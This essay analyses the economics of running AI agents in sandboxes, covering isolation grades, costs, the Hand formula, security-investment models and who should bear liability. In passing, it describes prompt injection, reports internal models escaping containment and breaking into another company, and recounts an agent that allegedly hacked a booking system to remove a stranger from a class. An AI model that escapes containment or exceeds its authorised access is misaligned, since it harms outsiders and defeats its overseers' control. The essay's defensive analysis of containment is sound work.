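# Running AI systems in sandboxes: whether it is worth the cost, and who should pay

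## What it means to deploy AI in a sandbox, and what the costs are

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change and contact. Software engineers have long used sandboxes for code they have no reason to trust: web browsers open pages in them, and analysts run captured malware in them. Sandbox deployment means putting an AI system to real use while it runs inside such an environment, as opposed to only testing it there. (A "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator relaxes or supervises rules for a trial, shares only the name.)

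Sandboxing matters for AI mainly because of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, open files or browse websites. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that goes wrong can delete a folder or email out a password. In most agents, the model that decides what to do runs on its developer's servers, while the tools run on whatever machine holds the work. The sandbox surrounds the tools, so it does not keep the conversation private. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that the user's prompts and every file the model reads still go to the model's provider.

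Sandboxing a deployed AI system has costs, and the people who bear them are often not the people it protects. People therefore disagree about whether sandboxing is worth the costs, who should bear them, and whether firms that sandbox voluntarily can keep doing it while their competitors don't.

### One agent, one task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, upgrade an outside library, and submit the result for colleagues to review. Ghosh (2026) observes in *Tracekit Box* that an agent doing a job of this size needs network access, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that each of these can also be used to do harm. The model can do harm without being malicious, because much of what an agent reads (a web page, a bug report, the notes that come with a library) is written by strangers. They can plant instructions there that the model then follows, which security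 researchers call prompt injection.

The agent begins by reading the project and running the test. The test depends on compilers, libraries and settings stored elsewhere on the machine, so a sandbox that showed the agent only the project folder would often make the job fail. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives this as the reason why Codex, the company's coding agent, may by default read nearly everything its user may read. That can include a settings file outside the project that contains secret keys. By contrast, in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the chip company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, recommends blocking reads outside the project but leaves this off its list of mandatory controls.

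The two companies agree on limiting where an agent can write files. Codex may edit files inside the project folder, except in the subfolders that hold its own settings and the project's version history. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the project and writes to configuration files anywhere. Changes an agent makes to a settings file can later take effect in a program that runs outside the sandbox.

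The upgrade comes next and needs a download, but Codex starts with the network off by default. This prevents uploads of stolen data, but it also blocks the new library until somebody grants access. The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of approved addresses that a separate program enforces from outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that limits on files and limits on the network only work together, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it manages to read, and one with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and reach the network.

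The agent needs a key to submit its work to the service where the team keeps its code. In Ghosh's design, the real key never enters the sandbox. The agent holds a placeholder, and a program on the host (the computer that runs the sandbox) replaces it with the real key only in outgoing requests to the addresses the key is meant for. The agent's edits come back as a patch, and a separate program that the agent can't reach accepts or rejects each file before the project is changed.

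These measures don't ensure that the agent does its work well. Ghosh says that the sandbox controls whom the agent may contact, not what it sends them, and that an intact record doesn't prove the job was done correctly. A faulty edit inside the project is harmful, but it isn't a containment failure, because the sandbox allowed it. A containment failure occurs only when a system reaches something that its sandbox should have kept from it.

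### Grades of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how hard they are to escape. Most of the difference depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every request a program makes for files, memory or a network connection.

The lightest grade of sandbox applies operating-system rules to one program, commonly through Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. The kernel blocks any request outside the rules, so the agent can't open forbidden files or network addresses by ordinary means. But the agent still makes requests directly to the machine's own kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. The rules also cover only the programs they are applied to. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file tools and add-ons, which run directly on the host.

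A container is a packaged environment for running a program. It uses the host machine's kernel, but the program inside can see only the parts of the host that someone has deliberately shared with it. All the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so one kernel bug weakens the isolation of every container. A tool called gVisor reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the host.

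A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel must still break the program that runs the virtual machine before it can reach the host. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that many cloud providers use microVMs for code they do not trust. An agent may still be able to reach outside the microVM through bugs in the program that runs it, or through anything the owner passes in, such as a shared folder or a network connection.

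A confidential virtual machine is one that the processor shields from the host's operating system. *Airlock* (2026) proposes putting the agent in one such machine and its supervisor in another, so that the limits and logs survive even if the agent takes over both its sandbox and the host. If they shared a machine, the supervisor would be protected from the host but not from the agent. Using two machines still leaves open whatever channels the agent needs for its work, and it relies on the chip and its firmware being sound.

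An air gap is complete separation from the internet and other outside networks. While it holds, it prevents theft and attack over the network. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn that an air gap is harder to maintain than it looks, because staff may create unplanned connections to work around technical problems, and that it does little to protect the hardware or test data inside from tampering. An air gap also cuts the agent off from any model on a developer's servers, so the organisation has to host the model itself inside the gap.

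This order is rough. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how either compares with a kernel-enforced tool like Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attack. Any sandbox with network access can also leak whatever the agent can read, so a microVM with unrestricted internet may protect outsiders less well than a few operating-system rules with the network off. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, describes a public taxonomy that scores a sandbox on seven layers, including separation from the host, network access, credentials and logging. The article calls this close to a standard definition of "sandboxed", but concedes that nearly all the product scores come from reading documentation rather than testing.

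### Who is able to install one

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work in its own business or product, and the user is the person who gives the system its tasks. A third party is anyone harmed by the system who did not build, deploy or use it. One company can hold several roles. For example, OpenAI develops Codex and also deploys it to its own staff. As deployer, it requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox and manages which addresses Codex may contact.

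When an agent runs on a person's laptop, the user can install anything from operating-system rules to a virtual machine, or nothing at all. The developer can build a sandbox into the product and choose its defaults. An employer can impose a sandbox, within limits. Anthropic lets organisations enforce Claude Code's built-in sandbox through central settings, but Claude Code does not require a container, so an employer who wants one everywhere needs separate device-management software to prevent staff from working outside it.

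When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor sets up the sandbox. A cloud session of Claude Code runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, so the user only has to set up an account. Users may still control some network settings. OpenAI, for instance, lets users of its hosted Codex choose between full internet access and a list of approved domains, but they cannot weaken the isolation of the machine the agent runs on.

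Many arrangements fall between the two. On GitLab, a platform where teams store and test code, group owners or administrators set the baseline rules for agents, and individual projects can extend them. According to GitLab, if the sandbox cannot start, the agent runs without protection unless an owner or administrator has turned on a setting that forbids it, so installing a sandbox does not guarantee that agents run inside it.

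Third parties cannot install anything in any of these cases. Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries that show why this matters. The first, between the sandbox and the host, protects the owner's machine. The second, between the sandbox and the rest of the world, protects the data inside and any outsiders the agent might attack. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A laptop owner has her own reasons to pay for the first boundary. But part of the benefit of the second goes to strangers, and if she spends too little on it, the damage to them is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

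### The kinds of cost

Setting up and maintaining a sandbox mostly takes labour. Someone has to reproduce a working environment inside it, write the allowlist, and revise both as the work changes. OpenAI cites the labour of rebuilding a personalised laptop inside a container as a reason Codex relies on operating-system rules instead. Unexpected problems can arise later. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that when Anthropic put its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor what the agent did. Exported logs now restore some of that visibility, but not in real time. But a sandbox also saves labour, because without one a person often has to approve the agent's actions one at a time, and NVIDIA's red team warns that people gradually start approving them without looking.

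Hosting cost is the price of the machine on which an agent runs its tools, paid whether or not the machine is isolated. Isolation overhead is the extra time, memory or money that isolation requires. How much the overhead matters depends on the job. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds a few milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes half a second to three seconds to reply. *Sandlock* (2026) considers commands that finish in 50 milliseconds, where the work of setting up a container can be far out of proportion to the command itself.

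Lost usefulness is the value of work that a system cannot do, or does worse, because it is confined. The blocked download is a small example. A larger one is Anthropic's chat service, where Claude runs code in a container that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's own files. Anthropic describes the possible damage as minimal and says that what Claude can do there is equally limited.

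Sandboxing can also delay research or release. Researchers may lose weeks to cumbersome containment, and a product may wait months while engineers build the sandbox. Missing safeguards can delay a product too. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. It expects wider release of comparable models as safeguards mature and defenders harden critical systems.

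People easily confuse the cost of hosting an agent with the added cost of isolating it, because engineers use "sandbox" for the whole machine on which an agent works. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on serving agents cheaply, counts all processor and memory costs as sandbox costs. It reports that they made up 16.4% of the total cost of running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on a benchmark of command-line tasks, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. An agent needs a processor and memory to compile code and run tests wherever it works, so these figures don't show how much isolation adds. The share has also grown because using the models has become cheaper. Among models above a fixed score on an earlier version of the same benchmark, the lowest listed price per million tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) fell from $4.50 for models released in November 2025 to about $0.11 for those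 released in July 2026, while the price of a rented cloud machine stayed level.

Suppose a job on GPT-6 Luna costs a dollar, of which 74 cents pay for the machine. If isolation accounts for a tenth of the machine's bill, confinement costs about seven cents. The tenth is an invented figure, and the real share can't be worked out from the 74 cents. A government that subsidised "sandbox costs" in the loose sense would mostly be paying for machines that firms would rent anyway. Rent counts as overhead only when a programmer rents a cloud machine purely to isolate an agent that could have run on her own laptop.

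### Light, medium and heavy containment

In 2016, before today's AI agents, Babcock and colleagues considered how to safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most tasks, in a laboratory. They thought earlier containment proposals were too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt, so they classified containment by the burden it puts on developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as developing and using a software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. They thought anything more than light containment was unnecessary for research at the time and unlikely to be adopted, but that light containment would probably not be enough for systems that had demonstrated an ability to improve themselves.

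*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) gives examples of each category of containment. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Possible medium measures include specialised hardware and constant outside supervision. Heavy containment might mean letting the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions, or putting its data centre somewhere very inaccessible. The paper also predicts more specifically which measures researchers would accept. Those who believed they were far from AGI would use only simple, convenient measures. Responsible researchers who knew they were close would have a good chance of accepting measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude, but in a race heavy containment would be "out of bounds", because whoever applied it would fall behind.

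This was reasoning about incentives, with no data on what any laboratory or firm had done. "The same order of magnitude" is also a generous allowance. It would include a project whose costs tripled, which a company selling an agent to customers is unlikely to regard as modest. Even the light measures in the guidelines, which people were expected to accept, relied on software with security flaws. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in it within the previous two years. They recommended layering several dissimilar mechanisms so that one bug would not compromise the whole system.

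A mechanism's category can change. Under the guidelines, one that runs fast but clashes with researchers' usual tools is medium, and it could become light once someone solves the compatibility problem. A light mechanism can also prove heavier in practice. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork inside its virtual machine, a light measure on the 2017 list, and the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company then moved the program that directs the agent onto the host and kept only the execution of code inside the virtual machine, a change whose effect on security it describes as minimal.

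## When isolation is worth its price: the economic reasoning

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A sandbox that removed this chance would be worth up to $10,000 a year, and one that halved it would be worth up to $5,000. The answer depends on whose losses are counted and on numbers that are hard to get.

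### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour readjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the Anna C. The barge soon broke loose, struck a tanker's propeller and began to leak. Nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, who was meant to look after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but it sank with its cargo of flour. The court's decision depended partly on whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended.

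Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability (P) that the vessel breaks away, the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where barges are always on the move. He also recognised that the burden of a precaution is not only financial. Even a man who lives aboard must sometimes go ashore, and Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in those busy wartime conditions, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

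The same variables apply to an AI agent. P and L are small for an agent that edits a copy of public code on a rented machine, and much larger for one with access to a company's live database. B includes the agent's lost usefulness as well as the cost of machines and labour. L includes harm to outsiders, because Hand based the owner's duty on the danger that a drifting vessel poses to others.

In its original form, the formula treats a precaution as all or nothing. But a bargee might fail to save the barge, and a sandbox stops only some accidents, so B should be compared with how much the precaution reduces P times L. Because precautions also come in degrees, economists apply the test at the margin, where more protection is worth buying until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. A sandbox can pass the simple test and fail the marginal one if a cheaper sandbox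 would have prevented most of the same losses.

### How much security to buy

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied marginal reasoning to a firm that wants to protect a set of information. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. The firm's expected loss is therefore v times L. Spending z dollars on security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm's net benefit is:

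[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has diminishing returns, so each dollar prevents less expected loss than the one before. Net benefit is highest when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

In one function from "The Economics of Information Security Investment", spending z on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to v / (αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. Suppose a breach would cost $400,000 and is certain without any spending (v = 1), and α is 0.00001. Spending $100,000 then halves the chance of a breach and reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Another dollar would save slightly less than a dollar, so $100,000 is the best amount to spend. That is 25% of the expected loss without any spending, the highest share possible with this function. Across the two families of functions the paper studies,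 the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of that expected loss, and it is often much lower.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this ceiling to controls on AI agents and concludes that a programme spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. The model doesn't support such a firm rule. It covers one threat in one period and assumes the firm cares only about average outcomes. It also assumes that new security spending has no fixed cost, whereas a sandbox may prevent nothing until someone has rebuilt a whole working environment inside it. As Gordon and Loeb acknowledge, a fixed cost raises the optimal total spending. With an expected loss of $500,000, a fixed cost of $50,000 would add ten percentage points to the share of that loss worth spending. If the fixed cost is large enough, the firm does best to spend nothing.

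Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function with diminishing returns. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He started from threats that enough money can remove completely, then adjusted his function to meet all the original conditions, and found that the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one smoothness condition, it could approach 100%. He also pointed out that there is no reason to assume Gordon and Loeb's functions describe any real system. A weaker lesson still holds, which is that a buyer should usually spend well below the expected loss if the last units of security are much more expensive than the first.

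### A sandbox that society wants and the firm declines

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident, which would cost the firm $5 million and other people $20 million. A sandbox costing $200,000 a year would cut that chance by three quarters.

The firm's own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the sandbox would reduce it by $75,000. Society's expected loss, including the firm's, is $500,000, and the sandbox would reduce it by $375,000. Because the sandbox costs $200,000, it would leave society $175,000 better off but the firm $125,000 worse off, so the firm declines to buy it.

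The table shows where each answer flips when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Society gains from the sandbox if | The firm gains from the sandbox if |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the sandbox | it is below $375,000 | it is below $75,000 |
| Share of the accident risk removed | it is above 40% | never, even at 100% |
| Loss from one accident | the total is above $13.3 million | the firm's own loss is above $13.3 million |
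| Yearly chance of an accident without the sandbox | it is above about 1.1% | it is above about 5.3% |

Better engineering alone would not persuade this firm to use a sandbox, since even a perfect one would save it only $100,000. The firm would use one if it had to bear at least $8.3 million of the damage to others, which is one argument for liability. But a firm that declines a sandbox isn't always neglecting the public. If the accident cost outsiders less than $8.3 million, the sandbox would cost society more than it saved. The same would be true if the sandbox's $200,000 cost didn't include lost usefulness and the confined agent did $175,000 less work a year.

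Society gains from the sandbox even though it costs 40% of society's expected loss, which is above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. The ceiling applies to the best amount to spend, and a purchase can be worthwhile without being the best one available. For example, a lighter sandbox that cost $60,000 and removed half the risk would leave society $190,000 better off, compared with $175,000 for the heavier one. The heavier sandbox costs $140,000 more and prevents only another $125,000 of expected loss. The firm would also decline the lighter sandbox, but buying it would leave the firm only $10,000 worse off, so a small fall in price could change its decision.

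Economists described this gap between private and social benefit long before firms deployed agents. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers noted in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities can make it rational for firms to spend less on cybersecurity than society would want. Firms can underinvest even when the victims are their own customers. In the model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, firms spend too little on protecting clients because clients can't observe the spending.

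The size of the gap for AI agents depends on how losses spread. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes two ways they can spread beyond the firm that deploys an agent. The agent's unauthorised actions can affect outside systems directly, or a disruption inside the firm can pass to others through shared systems. An agent that sorts invoices on an isolated machine is unlikely to cause losses in either way, so its owner can reasonably decide alone. The four-to-one ratio of outside to inside losses in the example better fits an agent with wide network access.

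### Losses whose probability nobody knows

A firm can estimate how often its agents delete the wrong folder by counting past cases, but it has none to count for an accident that has never happened and might cost billions. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because someone who faces ruin doesn't value a gamble at its average outcome. They also concede that there is no simple way to determine the probabilities of even ordinary breaches.

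A buyer can also work backwards and calculate how likely the disaster must be for the precaution to pay for itself. If the hypothetical sandbox removed three quarters of the chance of a $10 billion loss, it would cover its $200,000 cost if the yearly chance of that loss were about 1 in 37,500. The buyer then only has to judge whether the true chance is above or below that figure. This settles the matter if every plausible estimate falls on the same side. Otherwise, the calculation only shows where the estimates disagree. For example, if one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million, the sandbox is worth $7.5 million a year on the first estimate and $7,500 on the second.

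Risk aversion is a reason to buy the sandbox in such a case. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse firm would spend more than their model recommends, since it would rather pay a known sum than face a small chance of a huge loss. Taken too far, though, this reasoning justifies any precaution against any imaginable disaster. The best check is to ask for evidence that the sandbox would reduce the chance of that particular disaster. A good record of stopping accidental deletions is weak evidence that a sandbox would hold an agent capable of doing $10 billion of damage.

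Rare disasters also widen the gap between what a sandbox is worth to society and what it is worth to the firm. A firm worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, however much damage it does. At odds of 1 in 37,500, the sandbox is worth $200,000 a year to society and about $1,000 to the firm.

### Stronger systems and bolder owners

The example assumes that the sandbox keeps removing three quarters of the risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter about the containment failures revealed in July 2026, argues that robust containment will probably take years to achieve, while AI capabilities advance much faster than computer security. It gives no measurements of either rate to support this forecast. But the failures happened at two leading developers, in environments that were supposed to be sealed, so a buyer has good reason to doubt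 that a sandbox will stay as effective.

A weaker sandbox can still be worth buying, because a more capable agent may also do more damage. If the sandbox now removes only 30% of the risk, society still gains from it when an accident would cost more than $33.3 million. But at that size of loss, the remaining risk costs about $467,000 a year, compared with $125,000 in the original example. The sandbox can therefore be worth its cost even as the agent becomes more dangerous to run. Deciding whether to use the agent at all requires a separate comparison between the value of the agent's work and the cost of the sandbox plus the losses that the sandbox fails to prevent.

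Economic models differ on whether a firm should spend more on defence as its AI systems become more capable. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best level of spending depends on the AI's capability multiplied by the size of the loss from a breach. If this product is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on defence. Above 1, it should spend one less than the square root of the product for each unit of AI deployed. If the product rises from 4 to 16, for example, defence should rise from one unit to three per unit of AI. This result assumes that extra defence keeps working at every level of capability.

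Gordon and Loeb show what can happen when it doesn't. In one of their two families of functions, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With $400,000 at stake and the same α as before, the firm should spend nothing if an attack would succeed less than about 10% of the time, because the information is already fairly safe. It should also spend nothing above about 70%, because the money would barely reduce the risk. If a stronger agent raises a sandbox's vulnerability into that upper range, the owner would do better to give the agent fewer secrets, use a less capable model or not deploy it.

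The owner's behaviour can also weaken a sandbox. Someone who feels protected may give the agent more passwords, let it run unattended for longer or stop reviewing its work. The hypothetical sandbox cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. If these new habits make an accident four times as likely, the chance returns to 2%, and the $200,000 spent on the sandbox has not reduced the risk.

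But taking more risk can also have benefits, which the calculation should include. Suppose the firm stops approving the agent's actions by hand. This saves $160,000 a year in labour and doubles the underlying danger, so the chance of an accident with the sandbox is 1%. The firm's expected loss still falls by $50,000, for a total gain of $210,000, so it now buys the sandbox it had declined. Outsiders' expected loss also falls, from $400,000 to $200,000. NVIDIA warns that people start approving actions without looking, so dropping the approvals may sometimes add less danger than this. But the firm may relax its precautions further, because each relaxation saves it money while four fifths of the expected damage falls on other people.

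### Why a useful sandbox needs openings

Gordon and Loeb give an example of perfect security: a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which nobody can attack or use. Some people generalize from cases like this, objecting that a system is valuable only through its contact with the world, so a fully sealed system is worthless and any useful one is to some extent unsafe.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They had in mind a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, whose goals might be flawed. They concluded that confining it to answers might be safer than leaving it unrestricted, but that it would still be potentially dangerous. An answer is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a person who acts on a mistaken or manipulative answer can cause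 the harm that the system couldn't cause directly.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, make a similar point about whole markets. By a "sandbox economy" they mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, not a sandbox around a single agent. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. They say a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", because the agents must eventually deal with people and ordinary businesses. They also suggest that higher-risk sectors might first test agents in an impermeable sandbox. Such a test is useful only because testers can apply the results outside the sandbox.

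These arguments rule out zero contact but don't settle how much contact to allow. Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as something designers can adjust. For example, they propose that agents trade in a separate currency, which could slow the spread of a crash into the human economy. For an ordinary sandbox, designers can apply the marginal test to each opening in turn. An opening is worth making if the work it allows is worth more than the expected loss it adds.

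Suppose the firm in the example could let its agent download from an approved software library. This would add $300,000 worth of work a year and raise the chance of the $25 million accident by 0.2 percentage points, an expected cost of $50,000, so it is clearly worthwhile. Unrestricted internet access would add another $100,000 worth of work and raise the chance of the accident by a further full percentage point. That is an expected loss of $250,000 to society, but the firm would bear only $50,000 of it. The firm will therefore allow the access even though the loss to society exceeds the benefit. For the same reason, firms may leave the sandboxes they do install more open than outsiders would like.

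The danger of an opening depends on whether people can check what passes through it, as well as on how much does. A long mathematical proof that a separate program can verify may be safer to accept than one sentence of advice that nobody can check. People can therefore partly address the worry about Oracle AI by restricting a system to the kinds of answer they can verify. This makes the system less useful, and the loss probably grows as its abilities move further beyond their own.

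Tomašev and colleagues add that no single actor controls the permeability of an agent economy, because it results from many people's choices. An owner can decide what her agent may contact. Once that agent passes code or payments to other firms' agents, the damage from a fault also depends on what those firms let their agents contact.

### What measurement has to supply

To apply the test to real sandboxes, a buyer needs to know what isolation costs, separately from hosting. The buyer must then add the cost of maintaining the sandbox and the value of the usefulness lost, and subtract the value of any labour the sandbox saves. The marginal test requires these figures for several grades of isolation, because the buyer can't tell from the total for one grade whether a lighter sandbox would be a better purchase.

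*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates expected annual loss as the product of four quantities that a firm could try to measure: the number of actions an agent takes in a year, the share that are unsafe, the share of those that controls fail to contain, and the loss per escape. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year and one in 100,000 is unsafe. If the sandbox contains nine of the ten unsafe actions and an escape costs $50,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the sandbox actually contains only eight, the expected loss doubles. A small error in measuring containment can therefore change the decision, and such an error is easy to make with so few unsafe actions a year.

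These figures depend on good records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that an organisation which can't reconstruct what its agents did can't know what its controls are worth. The records would also have to cover losses outside the firm. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes the loss in that model and its extensions as a loss to the firm, so a company could fill in every variable correctly and still leave out most of the damage. Averages can also mislead. Five hundred accidents costing $50,000 each total the same as one costing $25 million, but a firm can learn from the small ones and might not survive the large one.

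The firm would need to measure the figure for containment on the model and settings it uses, and measure it again whenever it upgrades the model or gives the agent more freedom.

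## Who should pay: theories of allocation

The firm in the example turned down a $200,000 sandbox that would have left society $175,000 a year better off, because most of the benefit would have gone to outsiders. A government could order the firm to buy the sandbox, make it pay for all the damage its agent does, or buy the sandbox with taxpayers' money. This choice determines who pays first, but not who ends up poorer, since a firm can often recover the money from its customers.

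### The first cheque and the final bill

Pass-through is the share of a cost that a seller recovers by charging buyers more. Suppose a developer sells an agent to accountancy firms, and a new sandbox costs the developer $10 a month per subscription. The developer raises the price by $8, a pass-through of 80%. An accountancy firm then adds $6 to its clients' bills. The developer pays for the sandbox but bears only $2 of the cost. The firm bears another $2, and its clients bear the remaining $6.

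Competition can prevent a developer from passing the cost of a sandbox on to customers. If rivals sell a similar agent without a sandbox, a developer that raises its price loses customers, so it has to absorb most of the cost. A developer also can't pass on a cost if it already charges the most that buyers will pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) makes this assumption in an economic model with a single developer, so a tax comes out of the developer's profits. One-off costs are also hard to pass on, at least at first. Spending $1 million to build a sandbox doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so the most profitable price stays the same.

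Buyers can also pass costs back to the developer. If the law makes the accountancy firm buy the sandbox, the firm won't be willing to pay as much for the agent, and the developer may have to cut its price.

Who pays for an accident first still matters for safety, even if the cost is later passed on to customers, because the first payer gains by preventing accidents. A developer that expects $1 million a year in damages claims may build that sum into its prices, but it keeps the money if the accidents don't happen. Some lawyers even see passing on the cost as an advantage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when AI contributes to an injury, applies to AI companies an argument that Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California made in 1944. He reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries, with the risk then "distributed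 among the public as a cost of doing business". Otherwise, one injured person might bear the whole loss.

### Prevention, bargaining and shared care

Many economists think the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider, should bear its cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) uses this idea to decide who should be strictly liable, meaning who should pay for the harm however careful they were. Under its test, a court asks only which party was better placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss and act on the result, whereas under the Hand formula the court makes that comparison itself.

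If costs should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort, the developer should often pay for sandboxing an agent that runs on a laptop. If a million users would each need an hour to set up a sandbox, and the developer's engineers could build one into the product in 10,000 hours, the developer would need only a hundredth of the labour. But only the user knows which folders hold client records, and the user may be able to switch the sandbox off. The developer should therefore pay for harm caused by a badly built sandbox, and the user for harm caused by a reckless setting. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor should pay for isolating the machine because it controls it. A customer who chooses unrestricted internet access would still be responsible for that choice.

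*Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility similarly for agents that act through people's online accounts. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's authorised scope, the platform hosting the account for negligent security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper offers this division as a principle and acknowledges that its economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule.

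Courts may struggle to identify the least-cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's argument that changing technology makes this party too hard to identify, and that strict liability is preferable because courts don't have to try. The problem is serious for AI agents, since one software update can change who could have stopped an accident. But strict liability still requires deciding who is liable. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that liability tends to default to the nearest human operator, even one with little control. For example, an employee might be blamed because they approved the last of an agent's two hundred actions.

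The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people could bargain at no cost, they would agree on every worthwhile precaution, whoever the law made liable. In the example, the sandbox would save outsiders $300,000 a year in expected losses and leave the firm $125,000 worse off, so both sides would benefit if the outsiders paid the firm any amount between those two sums. But outsiders can't know beforehand which of them an accident will harm, and if a million people share the risk, the sandbox would save each of them only 30 cents a year. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person, who had no chance to negotiate over its sandbox beforehand.

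Bargaining works better between people who already have a contract. A laptop owner can choose a product with a stronger sandbox, and a company buying a hosted agent can negotiate how it is isolated and who pays for a breach. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts allocate losses between the deployer and the provider but not to the person harmed.

The developer and the deployer can often both reduce the risk. The same book cites Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, for the principle that a party that bears none of a loss will invest too little in preventing it. Splitting every loss equally doesn't solve this. Suppose each party could spend $120,000 on a precaution that prevents $200,000 of expected loss. If each pays half of any loss, each saves only $100,000 by taking the precaution, so neither takes it.

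The law could instead make the deployer pay if it was careless and the developer pay otherwise. The deployer then takes care to avoid paying, and the developer, expecting this, stands to gain the full $200,000 from its own precaution. For a laptop agent, the developer would pay for flaws in the sandbox, and an employer would pay if it had given the agent a master password. The same rule suits a hosted agent, but the vendor would pay more often because it controls more.

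### Beneficiaries and taxpayers

Another principle is that whoever gains from an activity should pay for its risks. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists several factors relevant to agents' unforeseeable actions, including whether risks are allocated in line with benefits. With a laptop agent, the user saves time and the developer earns subscription revenue, so they would share the cost. A vendor that hosts the agent would pay a larger share because it also earns rent on the machine.

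Charging those who benefit from an agent for its sandbox seems fair, and it makes the agent's price reflect the harm it does. But the party that benefits most may have no control over the sandbox, as when a customer makes a large profit from an agent on a vendor's machine. Who pays also depends on which benefit one counts. The agent benefits its user, but the barrier between the agent and the internet partly benefits strangers. If those who benefit from the barrier should pay for it, potential victims would be paying firms not to endanger them. Most people would reject that, just as they expect a factory to pay for its own filters.

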